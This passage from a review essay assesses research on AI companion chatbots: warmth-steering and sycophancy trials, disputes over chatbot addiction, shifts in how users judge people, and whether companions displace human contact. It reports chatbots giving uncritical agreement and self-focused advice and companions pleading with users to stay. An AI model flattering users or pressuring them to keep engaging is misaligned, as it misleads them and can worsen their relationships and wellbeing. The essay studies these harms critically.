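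This counts against the simplest supernormal account, on which every increase in a social cue draws a stronger response. It fits peak shift better, since peak shift also produces a preference with a limit. But λ raises many things at once, including humour, self-disclosure and claims to have feelings, and people may have disliked only some of them. A man who talks about his childhood wounds on a first date can put people off even if they don't mind how closely he listens. The trial also had no human conversation partner, so it can't show whether even the most appealing model drew a stronger response than a friend would.

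A developer who adjusts warmth to get the best ratings will stop near λ = 0.5, where people also become most attached and most inclined to want more, so the fall in appeal beyond that point offers little protection against attachment. Collecting ratings later would weaken but not remove the incentive to make chatbots warm, since the relationship-seeking models were still rated 4 points higher after 20 sessions. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the gap would have closed about 11 sessions later, but people's reactions to something new often level off.

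The chatbots people use have been moving toward this peak. Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Scores rose an average of 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 was about as warm as their steered model at λ = 0.28, more than halfway from the unsteered model to the most appealing setting.

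The series ends before the current generation of models, and the trend isn't uniform. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2026), a test of companion-like behaviour, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini kept firmer boundaries than the earlier o4-mini. Users complained that it was colder. A developer can therefore reverse the trend in one release, but may lose users' approval. *INTIMA* also found that models kept boundaries less well as users became more vulnerable.

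### Dependence or ordinary attachment

Partners in many good marriages also feel less excitement and more distress at parting, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that partners in a healthy relationship understand each other better as the novelty fades, whereas their participants felt less understood each week. This reply is partly convincing, but participants who talked to the cold models also felt less understood over time, and few friendships would seem very deep after 20 ten-minute conversations.

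Separation distress also rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI. People are often sad on the last day of a holiday or an evening class. The approaching end would explain why distress rose with every model, but not why people were sadder to leave the warm ones.

More fundamentally, separation distress isn't what Berridge and Robinson mean by "wanting". They argue that distress on stopping is neither necessary nor sufficient for addiction, because people can relapse long after the distress has gone. Their theory centres on the urge that a reminder sets off. The trial's question about future companionship comes closer to measuring that urge, but participants answered it with a considered forecast, and the cocaine experiment suggests that people can be poor judges of such urges. So the trial found a gap between pleasure and attachment, which may or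 may not involve the process that Berridge and Robinson discovered in rats.

Most of the measures are also self-reports. The goodbye test avoids this problem, but it gave the least clear result about warmth. Apart from willingness to share personal thoughts, average attachment scores were between 41.9 and 49.5 out of 100, so the typical participant leaned slightly towards disagreeing with the statements.

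Participants were also paid £12 an hour to talk to a chatbot they hadn't chosen, on topics from a menu. Random assignment makes the comparisons between models convincing, but payment hides whether people would come back unpaid, which is the clearest sign of wanting. The schedule may have made the conversations dull, but that can't fully explain why people tired of the warm models, because they came to like the cold ones more on the same schedule.

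People may keep using a companion they no longer enjoy for reasons largely unrelated to their own urges. The companions that Chen and Hiniker describe, for example, pleaded with users to stay. A user who stays out of guilt would look dependent to anyone who measured only time spent and enjoyment, but the remedy would be to stop the companion from pleading.

### The dispute over addiction

The summary of Anna Gausen's talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes "addiction-like patterns" in which people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Gausen works at the UK AI Security Institute, as do several of the trial's researchers. Her claim goes further than the trial, which measured intentions to seek companionship and found that 59% of participants came to like their chatbot more.

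Most of the other evidence for addiction comes from what users write about themselves. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* that chatbot addiction exists and takes three forms: escapist role-play, companionship and endless question-asking. They examined 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted to chatbots or feared that they were, according to UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026). The posts show that some people find their use hard to control, but they can't show how many, because the researchers chose posts for this concern. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* describes similar accounts from teenagers, some of whom struggled to quit.

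A larger study illustrates how easily the concepts blur. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, drew on 248,830 Reddit posts about companions and looked for the six components of behavioural addiction proposed by the psychologist Mark Griffiths:

- salience, when an activity dominates someone's thinking
- mood modification
- tolerance, or needing more of the activity over time
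- withdrawal
- conflict with the rest of life
- relapse

The researchers relabelled tolerance as "attachment to chatbot", although someone can be strongly attached to a friend without needing more and more contact. They linked mood modification most clearly to AI romantic partners, but people also commonly call family to feel better. Disruption to daily life is better evidence of a problem, and they found it more often with companions that acted as coaches or guardians. They inferred all of these signs from the text of posts and did not diagnose anyone.

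Distress when a companion changes is similarly ambiguous. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a 2026 review, likens users' reactions to the loss of Replika's erotic role-play to withdrawal, but acknowledges that they may not amount to a diagnosable condition. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) instead describes reactions to a companion's personality update as grief, which people can feel without having been addicted, as when a pet dog dies. In a study of 25 Replika users summarised in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, updates and glitches led people to give up the relationship, which is nearly the opposite of compulsive use.

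The most sceptical assessment is a 2026 review in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the team examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and found that they did not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The team used strict definitions, under which relying on a chatbot for reassurance does not by itself count as either. An attachment figure is someone a person wants to stay close to, turns to when distressed, relies on as a secure base for exploring the world, and misses when separated. Problematic use means losing control of the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm.

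By these standards, the Kirk trial gives only partial evidence of attachment. It measured distress at separation and, with one question, whether people wished they could talk to the AI about problems between sessions, which resembles turning to someone for comfort. It didn't test whether the AI made people more confident in the rest of their lives, as a secure base should. The trial is also little help in judging addiction, because participants had no unpaid habit to lose control of and weren't trying to stop.

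The review's list of 12 studies isn't exhaustive, and the team had to reconstruct and recheck it because the records of the original search were lost. Two of the studies hadn't been peer reviewed. Twelve studies that fail to show addiction are also weak evidence that it doesn't exist, particularly if it affects only a small minority. The psychiatric viewpoint *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) proposes treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, partly because of what clinicians have seen in vulnerable patients. A trial of the general population could easily miss such people, while a study of Reddit posts may include almost no one else.

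## Whether people come to judge others by the companion

Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a chatbot left many people more attached to it, but they didn't design their trial to test whether friends had started to seem worse by comparison. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far. It reports five studies with 3,075 American adults, with hypotheses and planned analyses published in advance. Lujain Ibrahim also led the warmth-training experiments described earlier.

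The chatbots all ran on GPT-4o but had different instructions. The sycophantic one agreed with users' views and gave support whether or not it was deserved. The neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides. Because GPT-4o tends to validate people without being told to, the researchers added a second step that removed validating language from the neutral replies. Two of the studies also had a challenging chatbot, which questioned users' reasoning. All three had the same instructions about tone, so the studies isolate the effect of agreement better than the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which compared an affirming chatbot with a disapproving one.

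### What people want from friends, and what agreement supplies

In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on. Some rated how important it would be to get various kinds of support from a person close to them, and others rated how important it would be to get the same support from an AI. In the second study, 391 people discussed such a situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot and rated the support they received. The table shows the differences, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

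| Kind of support | Wanted more from people than from AI | Received more from the sycophantic chatbot than from the neutral one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional: understanding and care | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem: validation and recognition of strengths | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty: confidence about what to do next | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational: practical advice and new perspectives | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

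People looked to friends and family mainly for understanding and validation, and the chatbot was better at supplying both when it agreed with them. Agreement made no clear difference to its practical advice. Nobody in the second study rated a friend, so although the results show that agreement brings a chatbot closer to a friend in these two respects, they don't show how close.

### Expecting friends to be harder work

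The third study tested whether one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot changes what people expect from their next conversation with a person. Each of 592 participants named the person they would normally go to for advice, discussed their situation with the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to be understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26). The effects were slightly larger (d = 0.21 and 0.29) among participants who had named a friend or relative instead of a romantic partner.

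With a d of 0.18, the two groups overlap almost completely. If you picked one person at random from each, the one who had used the sycophantic chatbot would expect more effort about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

These are also only predictions, since the study ended before anyone talked to their friend. A man might expect to have to explain a lot to his sister, then find that she understands him at once. His expectation could still matter if it stops him from calling her. The feeling of having talked enough is harder to interpret, because people also have it after a good talk with another friend, and it doesn't imply that they think less of the person they didn't call.

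### Three weeks of agreement

For the fourth study, the researchers recruited a sample that matched the US population on age, gender and ethnicity. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to a group with no AI task. The chatbot groups had four conversations a week for three weeks, each on a personal topic chosen from a list of 16. The chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations. About 84% of these participants completed all 12 sessions.

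Only one of the four main outcomes the researchers had named in advance differed significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups. Participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. The gap in favour of people was 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic chatbot, on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19). This difference appeared early and lasted throughout the trial. The sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect on how well participants felt other people understood them (d = −0.08), on their intellectual humility (d = 0.01) or on how they rated themselves against the average person (d = 0.06).

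The advice question referred to the chatbot each participant had been using, so the smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that participants had come to value their friends' advice less. People who eat at a good restaurant for three weeks will be more inclined to eat out than people who eat at a mediocre one, even if both groups think as highly of home cooking as before.

Satisfaction with real-world social interactions, the result that bears most directly on friends, averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). The gap is the same as if 19 in every 100 people had given a score one point lower. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people (d = −0.03), and Ibrahim and colleagues infer that the chatbot changed how people perceived their social lives rather than how they behaved.

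Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so this finding deserves less confidence than one on a main outcome. A study with many secondary measures is likely to show some differences by chance. The researchers corrected for comparing several chatbots within each set of hypotheses, and the result remained significant (p = 0.022), but that correction didn't cover all the study's measures together.

The lower satisfaction may also have been an accurate report of worse interactions. The researchers wanted situations where uncritical agreement could do real harm, so they chose topics in which the user had done, or was considering, something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic chatbot gave less prosocial and more self-focused advice than the others, and people reported stronger intentions to follow it. Suppose a woman refuses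 to help a friend move house after the chatbot supports the idea, and the friend is annoyed. Her social life is now slightly worse, and she can report this correctly without having raised her standard for friends.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested a related explanation, that sycophantic AI turns users against the people they are in conflict with. In an additional study of 1,099 people, participants did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, after one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot than after one with the neutral chatbot. This counts against the explanation, but twelve conversations might have more effect than one. The result also doesn't show what people did with the advice.

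The effects on the main outcomes were not concentrated among people with weaker social networks or more trust in AI advice. This suggests that the effects are not limited to lonely people, although detecting a difference between subgroups takes a much larger sample than detecting the overall effect.

Real companion use could have larger or smaller effects than those in the trial. Participants did not choose their chatbot, and it couldn't remember them, so they had less reason to grow attached to it than a Replika user has. But the researchers told the chatbot to agree and chose topics on which agreement was likely to matter, whereas in many everyday conversations there is nothing for a chatbot to be sycophantic about. Three weeks is also too short to tell whether the effects would grow, level off or fade. Participants felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot over time, whereas those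 in the trial by Kirk and colleagues felt less understood by theirs, so the direction of that trend may depend on the system and the topics.

### Why the mediation result doesn't prove the path

Ibrahim and colleagues also tried to find out why satisfaction was lower. Participants felt better understood by people than by their chatbot, but the gap was 0.56 points in the neutral group and only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. If people judge their friends against the chatbot, the smaller gap could explain the lower satisfaction.

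The researchers tested the idea with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. It multiplies two numbers:

indirect effect = (effect of the chatbot on the gap) × (association between the gap and satisfaction)

The indirect effect was −0.079, about 41% of the total difference of −0.19. After the researchers controlled for the gap, the remaining effect, about −0.11, was no longer significant. Feeling understood by the AI did not explain the difference on its own. The researchers conclude that satisfaction fell because the AI came close to matching the people in participants' lives. We would expect this if people's standard had changed.

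But the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots and not the gaps, so the first number in the product comes from an experiment and the second from a correlation. Suppose a man quarrels with his brother in the second week. He feels less understood by people, which narrows the gap, and he is less satisfied with his social life. The AI caused neither change, yet his answers strengthen the association between a narrower gap and lower satisfaction. Dissatisfaction could also come first and make people feel less understood. The remaining effect of −0.11 is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show it is zero.

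There is a further difficulty, because the gap is a difference between two feelings:

gap = understood by people − understood by AI

Feeling understood by people is closely related to satisfaction with them, so the gap (people minus AI) will tend to go with satisfaction even if nobody compares friends with chatbots. Suppose that satisfaction equals how well people understand you, and that a sycophantic chatbot makes users feel 0.4 points better understood by AI and changes nothing else. If the two feelings vary equally and independently, each extra point of gap goes with half a point more satisfaction. The analysis would then report an indirect effect of −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2 and a direct effect of +0.2 that cancels it, although the chatbot had no effect on satisfaction. The trial did find lower satisfaction, so it doesn't match this example, but part of the 41% could arise in the same way.

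The mediation results show another limit of the method. Feeling understood by the AI accounted for 59% of the effect on advice-seeking, the helpfulness of the conversations for 48%, and positive mood for 34%. These shares add up to 141%, so they must overlap and can't be three separate causes.

A better test would vary how understood people feel while keeping the advice the same. Two chatbots could give the same advice, but only one would first show that it understood the user's situation. If only that chatbot's users became less satisfied with their friends, bad advice could not be the reason, and comparison with the chatbot would be a much more likely one.

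### Sycophantic AI compared with no AI

Either chatbot or both could have caused the difference between 5.51 and 5.70. The sycophantic one may have lowered satisfaction, or the neutral one may have raised it, since a balanced view of a quarrel may help someone end it. Both could also have lowered satisfaction by different amounts.

A comparison with the group without AI might have settled this, but that group answered only the first and last surveys, and the main article reports the satisfaction result only against the neutral chatbot. The trial is therefore evidence that a chatbot's agreement affects how people feel about their social lives, but not that discussing problems with a chatbot leaves people less satisfied than they would have been without one.

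An experiment on giving up AI comes closer to the missing comparison. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others (β = −0.10), and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI (β = −0.16). Some had asked other people for help they would otherwise have got from AI.

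This makes it harder to assume that a neutral chatbot has no social effects. But 84.4% of participants used AI most often for productivity, so the results are weak evidence about companionship. People can also become less lonely because they see their friends more, without thinking any better or worse of them.

### Which style people choose

In the fifth study, 500 people had short conversations with all three chatbots, in random order and without labels, and chose the one they most wanted to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, but not that it had given the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to praise its objectivity.

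Each conversation lasted only three turns, so participants judged by first impressions, much as raters do when they choose between replies to provide feedback for training a model. The study also measured their choice only once, so it can't show whether preferences drift.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a menu of styles probably won't be enough to protect users from sycophancy. That seems right if people choose as these participants did, by trying each style briefly. But the participants didn't know which chatbot was sycophantic or how it might affect their satisfaction with friends. The researchers suggest testing whether telling people this would change their choices.

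### Harsher judgment without a higher standard

People might also become harder on others because they carry over habits from using chatbots. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, call this norm leakage. Users can give a chatbot curt orders without thanking it or apologising, and may then start to treat colleagues the same way.

Their clearest evidence comes from experiments by Tey and colleagues with 1,261 people. Everyone interacted with the same GPT-4 model, but some believed it was an AI and others believed it was a person called Alex. Those who believed it was an AI used more demanding language and showed less positive emotion. Afterwards, they judged an unrelated person's work more harshly (d = 0.24).

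A raised standard doesn't explain this result well. Both groups had the same partner, but the group that knew it was an AI seems to have enjoyed the interaction less. If people had judged the stranger against that partner, this group should have been more lenient, if anything. They may instead have stayed in a demanding frame of mind.

Gu and colleagues also describe experiments by Kim and McGill in which artificial agents with social and emotional abilities made people seem less human and made participants more tolerant of people being mistreated. This is nearly the reverse of a contrast effect, since participants came to see humans as more like machines.

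These experiments mostly capture short-term effects, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how long such effects last or how large they are in ordinary life. They also propose that sycophancy makes norm leakage worse, but this still needs testing. Even so, the experiments show that a person who becomes more critical of others after using AI isn't necessarily comparing them with the AI.

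### What companion users say about other people

Some users explicitly compare people with their companions. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, a 19-year-old man described his companion on Grok as the perfect model and humans as imperfect ones. He said he now noticed people's bad qualities immediately, and he thought this made him a better judge because he could "compare them to a perfect system". Another man wanted a future partner to be more obedient and to accept him unconditionally, as his companion did, though he knew this wasn't realistic. A woman said her companion, which played a multimillionaire chief executive, had made such men seem easy to find.

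Participants in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, all of whom had intimate relationships with an AI, made similar comparisons. One woman called her companion her soulmate and her husband "the daily necessity". A man contrasted his companion, whose unspoken thoughts appeared on the screen, with an ex-girlfriend who had made him guess what she liked. No human partner can show her thoughts that way. At least eight of the 30 participants said they had become less motivated to engage with friends and family, partly because people aren't always available.

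One participant said that her friends found her more calculating and that she got upset as soon as anyone disagreed with her. Her therapist had first suggested talking to AI to relieve her emotions, but later advised her not to rely on it too much.

Other users report that their companions have helped them get along better with people. A student in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* called her companion a "trial run" for human relationships. Its pep talks gave her the confidence to approach people when she started college, and she made many good friends. In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, a woman who used to lose her temper over complaints at work said talking to her companion had helped her stay calm. Another said her relationship with her human partner improved once the AI had relieved some of her stress.

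A single user can report both kinds of change. One woman in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* grew up in a family that lashed out when frustrated. Her companion taught her to recognise her emotions and pause before acting on them, and she became more patient when other people lost their temper. But after so much validation, she found it harder to comfort someone going through a bad time. An average could show no change in a case like hers, since becoming more patient and becoming less able to comfort others might cancel out.

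Raised expectations aren't always unreasonable. A 20-year-old woman had dated a man who would not listen to her at all, and using a chatbot made her realise that she wanted a partner who would. Her standard rose from a very low level to one that many ordinary partners can meet.

Having an ideal companion can even lead someone to ask less of a human partner. Another 20-year-old woman saw her companion as close to her ideal type. She said that, having experienced this relationship, she could probably accept a marriage arranged by her family, even a loveless one, as long as it didn't harm her or her interests. She seems to have stopped looking to a husband for love, rather than holding husbands to the companion's standard.

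A third woman thought that continuing to see real people alongside her AI relationship gave her a clearer sense of what people can realistically do. The moving-standard model also implies that spending time with both people and AI companions keeps expectations closer to ordinary human levels.

### What self-selected accounts can show

These accounts show that people can come to judge others by a companion. They also reveal distinctions that a satisfaction score misses, such as the difference between expecting more comfort and being less able to give it. They can't show how common such changes are, because the participants are unusual. For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, researchers contacted more than 200 bloggers but accepted only people who were still in a relationship with an AI and had written at least ten public posts or comments about it. This excluded anyone who had lost interest or left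 the AI for a human partner. *If I Can See You* also required participants to be in a close relationship with an AI at the time. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* has a broader sample in this respect, since six of its 16 participants had ended their relationships.

Surveys in the same communities have the same difficulty. For *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) advertised a survey on Reddit, Discord and TikTok, received 502 responses, and had 43 left after removing spam and low-quality answers. They don't present the 43 responses as representative of companion users.

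The accounts also cannot establish what caused the changes. Many participants turned to AI because they were lonely, had difficult families or had been through a painful breakup, so some of their dissatisfaction with people came before the companion. They also had to remember how they felt months earlier. Participants whose friends mock AI relationships have a reason to emphasise the benefits, and those who regret the relationship may blame it for too much.

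*The AI Amplifier Effect* proposes that a companion intensifies whatever emotional direction its user is already taking. People inclined to grow become more confident, and people inclined to avoid others withdraw further. This explanation is too easy to apply in hindsight, because almost anyone who improves can seem to have been ready to improve. Testing it requires measuring people before they start using a companion. Ibrahim and colleagues did this for agreeableness, trust in AI advice and the strength of people's social networks, and found no sign that the effects depended on them. They did not measure avoidance or self-centredness, so the amplifier account could still be right.

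### Which preferences changed

The evidence differs considerably across the four kinds of preference drift.

| Kind of change | Most relevant evidence | Assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard of comparison | More expected effort and lower satisfaction in the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues; users who compare people with a "perfect system" | Some support for a small average change, though worse interactions could also explain the lower satisfaction |
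| Stated inclination | The smaller gap between the chatbot and close others as sources of advice | The best experimental support, though people may have moved toward the chatbot without moving away from friends |
| Behaviour | Time spent with other people over three weeks | No detectable change |
| Values endorsed on reflection | A few statements in interviews | Almost untested |

The table leaves out the harsher judgments in the experiments by Tey and colleagues because they probably reflect a habit in dealing with people rather than a change in what anyone wants from other people.

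Changes in values are the hardest to assess. The man who wished for an obedient partner knew that his wish was unrealistic, so his considered view may have changed less than his desires. The man who compared people with a perfect system comes closer to a change in values, because he approved of his new standard and thought it helped him judge people. Researchers could look for such changes by asking people, before and after months of use, how much patience friends owe one another and whether they want to keep their current expectations.

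## Whether people withdraw from human company

In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a sycophantic chatbot spent about as much time with others as people who used a neutral one. But few friendships lapse in three weeks, and both groups used AI. To find out whether AI companions draw people away from one another, researchers need to follow users for longer or compare them with people who use AI less, and several teams have now done one or the other.

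### Displacement and its rivals

Whether an AI companion displaces human company depends on what its user would otherwise have done. A man who talks to Replika for an hour every night has not given up any human company if he used to spend that hour watching television alone. AI can also displace human company without acting as a companion, as when a woman asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of ringing her mother.

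There are at least three rival accounts of how an AI companion affects human contact. It may add to that contact, because someone who has talked through a bad day with it is more willing to go out. It may substitute for people when someone has nobody to see. Or a shy person may practice with it and then talk to people more.

*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), the published plan for a large French trial, lists observations that would distinguish the first of these accounts from displacement. If AI conversations support people's social lives, users should eat fewer meals alone, meet friends more often and be more satisfied with their relationships. If the conversations replace people, the opposite should happen. It is easy to add similar predictions for the other accounts, and for what should happen when someone stops using the AI.

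| Account | Human contact after use begins | Human contact after use ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Displacement | Falls | Recovers |
| Addition | Rises | Falls back |
| Stand-in | Stays low | Stays low |
| Practice | Rises gradually | Stays higher |

Researchers have to measure loneliness and isolation separately. Loneliness is the feeling of lacking company, and isolation is the actual lack of it. A widow can see her children every day and still be lonely. An AI companion could make someone less lonely but more isolated, so a study that measures only loneliness can't detect withdrawal.

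### Relief after a conversation

Companions can make people feel less lonely for a while. Earlier evidence came mostly from people who already used the apps, and those the apps didn't help had presumably stopped using them. De Freitas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, ran experiments to avoid this problem. Knowledge at Wharton reports that a chatbot instructed to be useless had no effect on loneliness, and one that was helpful without being empathetic had a small effect. A friendly, empathetic chatbot had the largest effect. After 15 minutes with it, people felt significantly less lonely, by about as much as after talking to a person. The benefit appeared again in a week-long study with daily conversations.

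The person compared with the AI companion was a stranger, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The companion also relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based AI assistant. That benefits someone who would otherwise spend the evening watching YouTube. But it doesn't show whether companions draw people away from human company, because someone who feels better after a chat may call a friend or may no longer feel the need to.

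### Two weeks with a classmate or a chatbot

Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, and her colleagues tested whether the relief accumulates. Li first reported the experiment in her thesis, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (2025), and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* later published it. The researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted another first-semester student, chosen at random. Others texted "Sam", a chatbot instructed to listen actively and show care. The rest wrote one sentence about their day.

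Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a classmate and by about 2% in the other two groups, one of which texted a chatbot, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students in both texting groups felt better straight after a conversation, as De Freitas's results would suggest, but only the conversations with classmates left them less lonely at the end.

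*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that when the researchers analysed the messages, they found Sam had offered more empathy and engagement than the human partners. This resembles the fourth condition for a supernormal stimulus, a stronger cue without a matching gain in what the cue usually brings. It doesn't meet the third condition, because the stronger cue didn't draw a stronger response. A third of the human pairs exchanged contact details to stay in touch, while very few students kept talking to Sam.

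One possible explanation is that people need to give support as well as receive it. The students showed Sam much less empathy than they showed one another. A classmate can also invite a student to a study group. But the human pairs had an advantage because they had met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. Few of the students were very lonely to begin with, so the result may not apply to people who are.

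The experiment shows what students would lose if a chatbot replaced another activity, but not how often this happens. A student loses a sizeable benefit by texting a chatbot instead of a classmate, but nothing by texting it instead of writing a line in a diary.

### A month of daily conversations

The best-known trial of regular use came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

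The March 2025 version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reported that people who used voice ended the month slightly less lonely than people who used text, for the same amount of use. The revised abstract reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions. People who chose to talk to the chatbot for longer did end up lonelier and socialised less, even after accounting for their answers at the start. This is a correlation, so they may have talked more because their month was going badly.

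This trial could hardly have detected displacement. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether chatbots or something else, such as the season or the holidays, caused the slight fall in both loneliness and socialising during the study. The average participant also talked to ChatGPT for only 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month. And the researchers measured socialising with a scale that largely counts the relatives and friends someone is in touch with or can turn to, so it could miss a person who skips several evenings out but keeps those relationships.

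In the French trial, Fréget and colleagues asked half of the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026) reports that the AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the comparison group, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) adds that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the AI group spent less time in person with friends and family, even though they found the conversations pleasant.

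This is the strongest evidence for displacement so far, because it comes from a large randomised trial and includes a count of something people did. The effects could still be small, because the trial was designed to detect differences of about 0.06 standard deviations, which is far too small to notice in any one person.

A brief daily chat also takes too little time to replace many dinners, so lost time probably isn't the explanation. Fréget told Fortune that AI conversations might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people slightly less inclined to go out. If so, some of the harm may come from dwelling on personal problems for a month, which people could also do with a notebook. A group asked to keep a diary about the same topics would have shown how much of the harm was due to AI. Participants also chose their own tools and reported their own use, and many would never have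 started such conversations if the researchers hadn't asked them to.

The result doesn't contradict the trial by Kirk and colleagues, who found no effect on health after a month. They mainly compared warm chatbots with cold ones, and two chatbots can have equal effects even if both leave people worse off than no chatbot would.

### Two weeks without AI

If AI displaces human contact, that contact should recover when people stop using AI. Zhao and colleagues, whose participants became less lonely during two weeks without AI assistants, also measured social life. Compared with people who gave up AI for one day, those who gave it up for two weeks had more frequent in-person interactions (β = 0.18) and felt better supported (β = 0.10). In daily reports they also interacted with more people, and this difference grew over the two weeks. The average increase in time spent socialising was not quite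 statistically significant (p = 0.077), but it also grew from day to day. Working time didn't change.

Most participants mainly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the displacement here consists of asking it for things like recipes instead of asking another person. The researchers asked people who had stopped using it for two weeks how their social lives had changed, and 41.5% described an improvement while 42.3% described little or no change. Only 7.7% mentioned turning to people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, so this displacement may explain only part of the improvement. Others said they had fewer distractions or felt more present in conversations.

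The effect of stopping AI use on loneliness did not depend on how much time people had spent on it each day, but people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more. This suggests that AI does not simply use up hours, since the heaviest users would then have gained most from stopping. Perhaps people lose the habit of asking others only gradually.

These results call for caution because participants knew what they had given up, and those in the two-week group received $80 for complying, so some may have treated the two weeks as a self-improvement project. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The researchers adjusted for this, but no adjustment can fully replace the missing answers. Even so, the two trials that compared AI use with little or no extra use, one by adding conversations and the other by taking AI away, found results in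 the same direction.

### Loneliness as a cause of use

Surveys of companion users cover the people we most want to know about, but those people chose to use companions, often because they were lonely. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), for example, found that people who used companion chatbots more had smaller social networks, but noted that these users might have withdrawn from people or might have turned to chatbots to make up for a lack of company.

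Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI (*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026). Only 11.8% named companionship as their main reason for using it, though 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". People who used it mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users (β = −0.48), but heavier use in general was associated with higher well-being (β = 0.27).

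The negative link between companionship and well-being was stronger among people who used the chatbot intensively or confided in it more. Neither pattern appeared when the researchers identified companionship from users' own descriptions of the relationship. Among the conversations that 237 participants shared, 60.8% of those with the most disclosure involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. Writing about such troubles doesn't usually cause them, so confiding may be more a sign of low well-being than a cause of it.

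People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were also more likely to use the chatbot for companionship, as we would expect from both the stand-in account and plain loneliness. But the chatbot didn't seem to make up for what they lacked. Having a small network was associated with low well-being about as strongly whether or not people used the chatbot this way.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026), by the same group, followed Character.AI users for about a year, and 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. Those who were more engaged with chatbots at that point spent less time with people in person (β between −0.14 and −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Earlier engagement did not directly predict later well-being once the researchers controlled for later engagement.

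The study's design can't establish the title's claim of lower well-being "through lower human interaction". The researchers measured chatbot use and in-person time in the same follow-up survey, so someone may have lost touch with friends first and then turned to the chatbot. The estimated effect is also small. A person one standard deviation higher in chatbot engagement would be only about 0.02 standard deviations lower in well-being through reduced human interaction.

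Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries repeatedly over 12 months, which helped them study the order of events. When people used chatbots more for social purposes, they tended to report more emotional isolation later. Emotional isolation also predicted more chatbot use later, to a similar degree. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more use, but use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

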